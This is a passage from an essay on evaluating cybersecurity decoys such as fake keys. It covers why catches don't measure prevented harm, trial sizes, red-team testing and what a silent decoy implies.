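Even a confirmed catch doesn't show how much harm the decoy prevented. Without the decoy, an intruder who used a fake key might have found a real one, given up, or been caught by another alarm. A company can't repeat the attack without the decoy to find out, as researchers can in a laboratory.

Comparing companies that use decoys with companies that don't is a poor substitute for a randomised trial. Companies that install decoys tend to have larger security teams and better monitoring, so they would probably suffer less harm even without them. The comparison could also make decoys look less effective than they are, if companies buy them because attackers have already singled them out.

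A fair trial would assign decoys to organisations at random, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 5% of organisations have a serious breach each year and decoys prevent a quarter of these. A one-year trial would need about 4,200 organisations with decoys and 4,200 without for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If decoys prevented half, it would still need about 900 in each group. With 121 organisations split into two equal groups, there would be on average three breaches in the group without decoys and two or three in the other, too small a difference to show whether decoys work.

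A trial with hired red teams would be cheaper. The NCSC or a large company could place decoys on a random half of a group of similar networks, send the same kinds of testers to all of them, and compare what the testers stole and how soon the defenders noticed. Hired testers differ from criminals, as they did in the laboratory experiments, but the networks and security teams would be real. The networks without decoys should get equal money and staff time for patching.

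### What a quiet decoy means

Most decoys never produce an alert. There may have been no intruder, or the intruder may have missed the decoy or recognised it and left it alone. The alarm may also be broken. An intruder who recognises a fake key and ignores it leaves nothing for the defender to count, whereas a bomb dropped on a dummy airfield left a crater.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an intruder gets into a company's network during a year, and that working decoys would catch 60% of intruders. After a year without alerts, the chance that an intruder got in falls to about 9%. If there is also a 50% chance that the alarms stopped working before the year began, the figure is about 15%. A manager who treats the lack of alerts as proof of safety and cuts the budget for other monitoring may be worse off than if he had no decoys.

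Defenders can rule out a broken alarm by accessing the decoy themselves every month and checking that the alert reaches someone who will act on it. This doesn't show whether an intruder would find the decoy or believe it was real. To learn that, defenders need testers who attack the network without knowing where the decoys are, and they have to repeat the test when the network changes.
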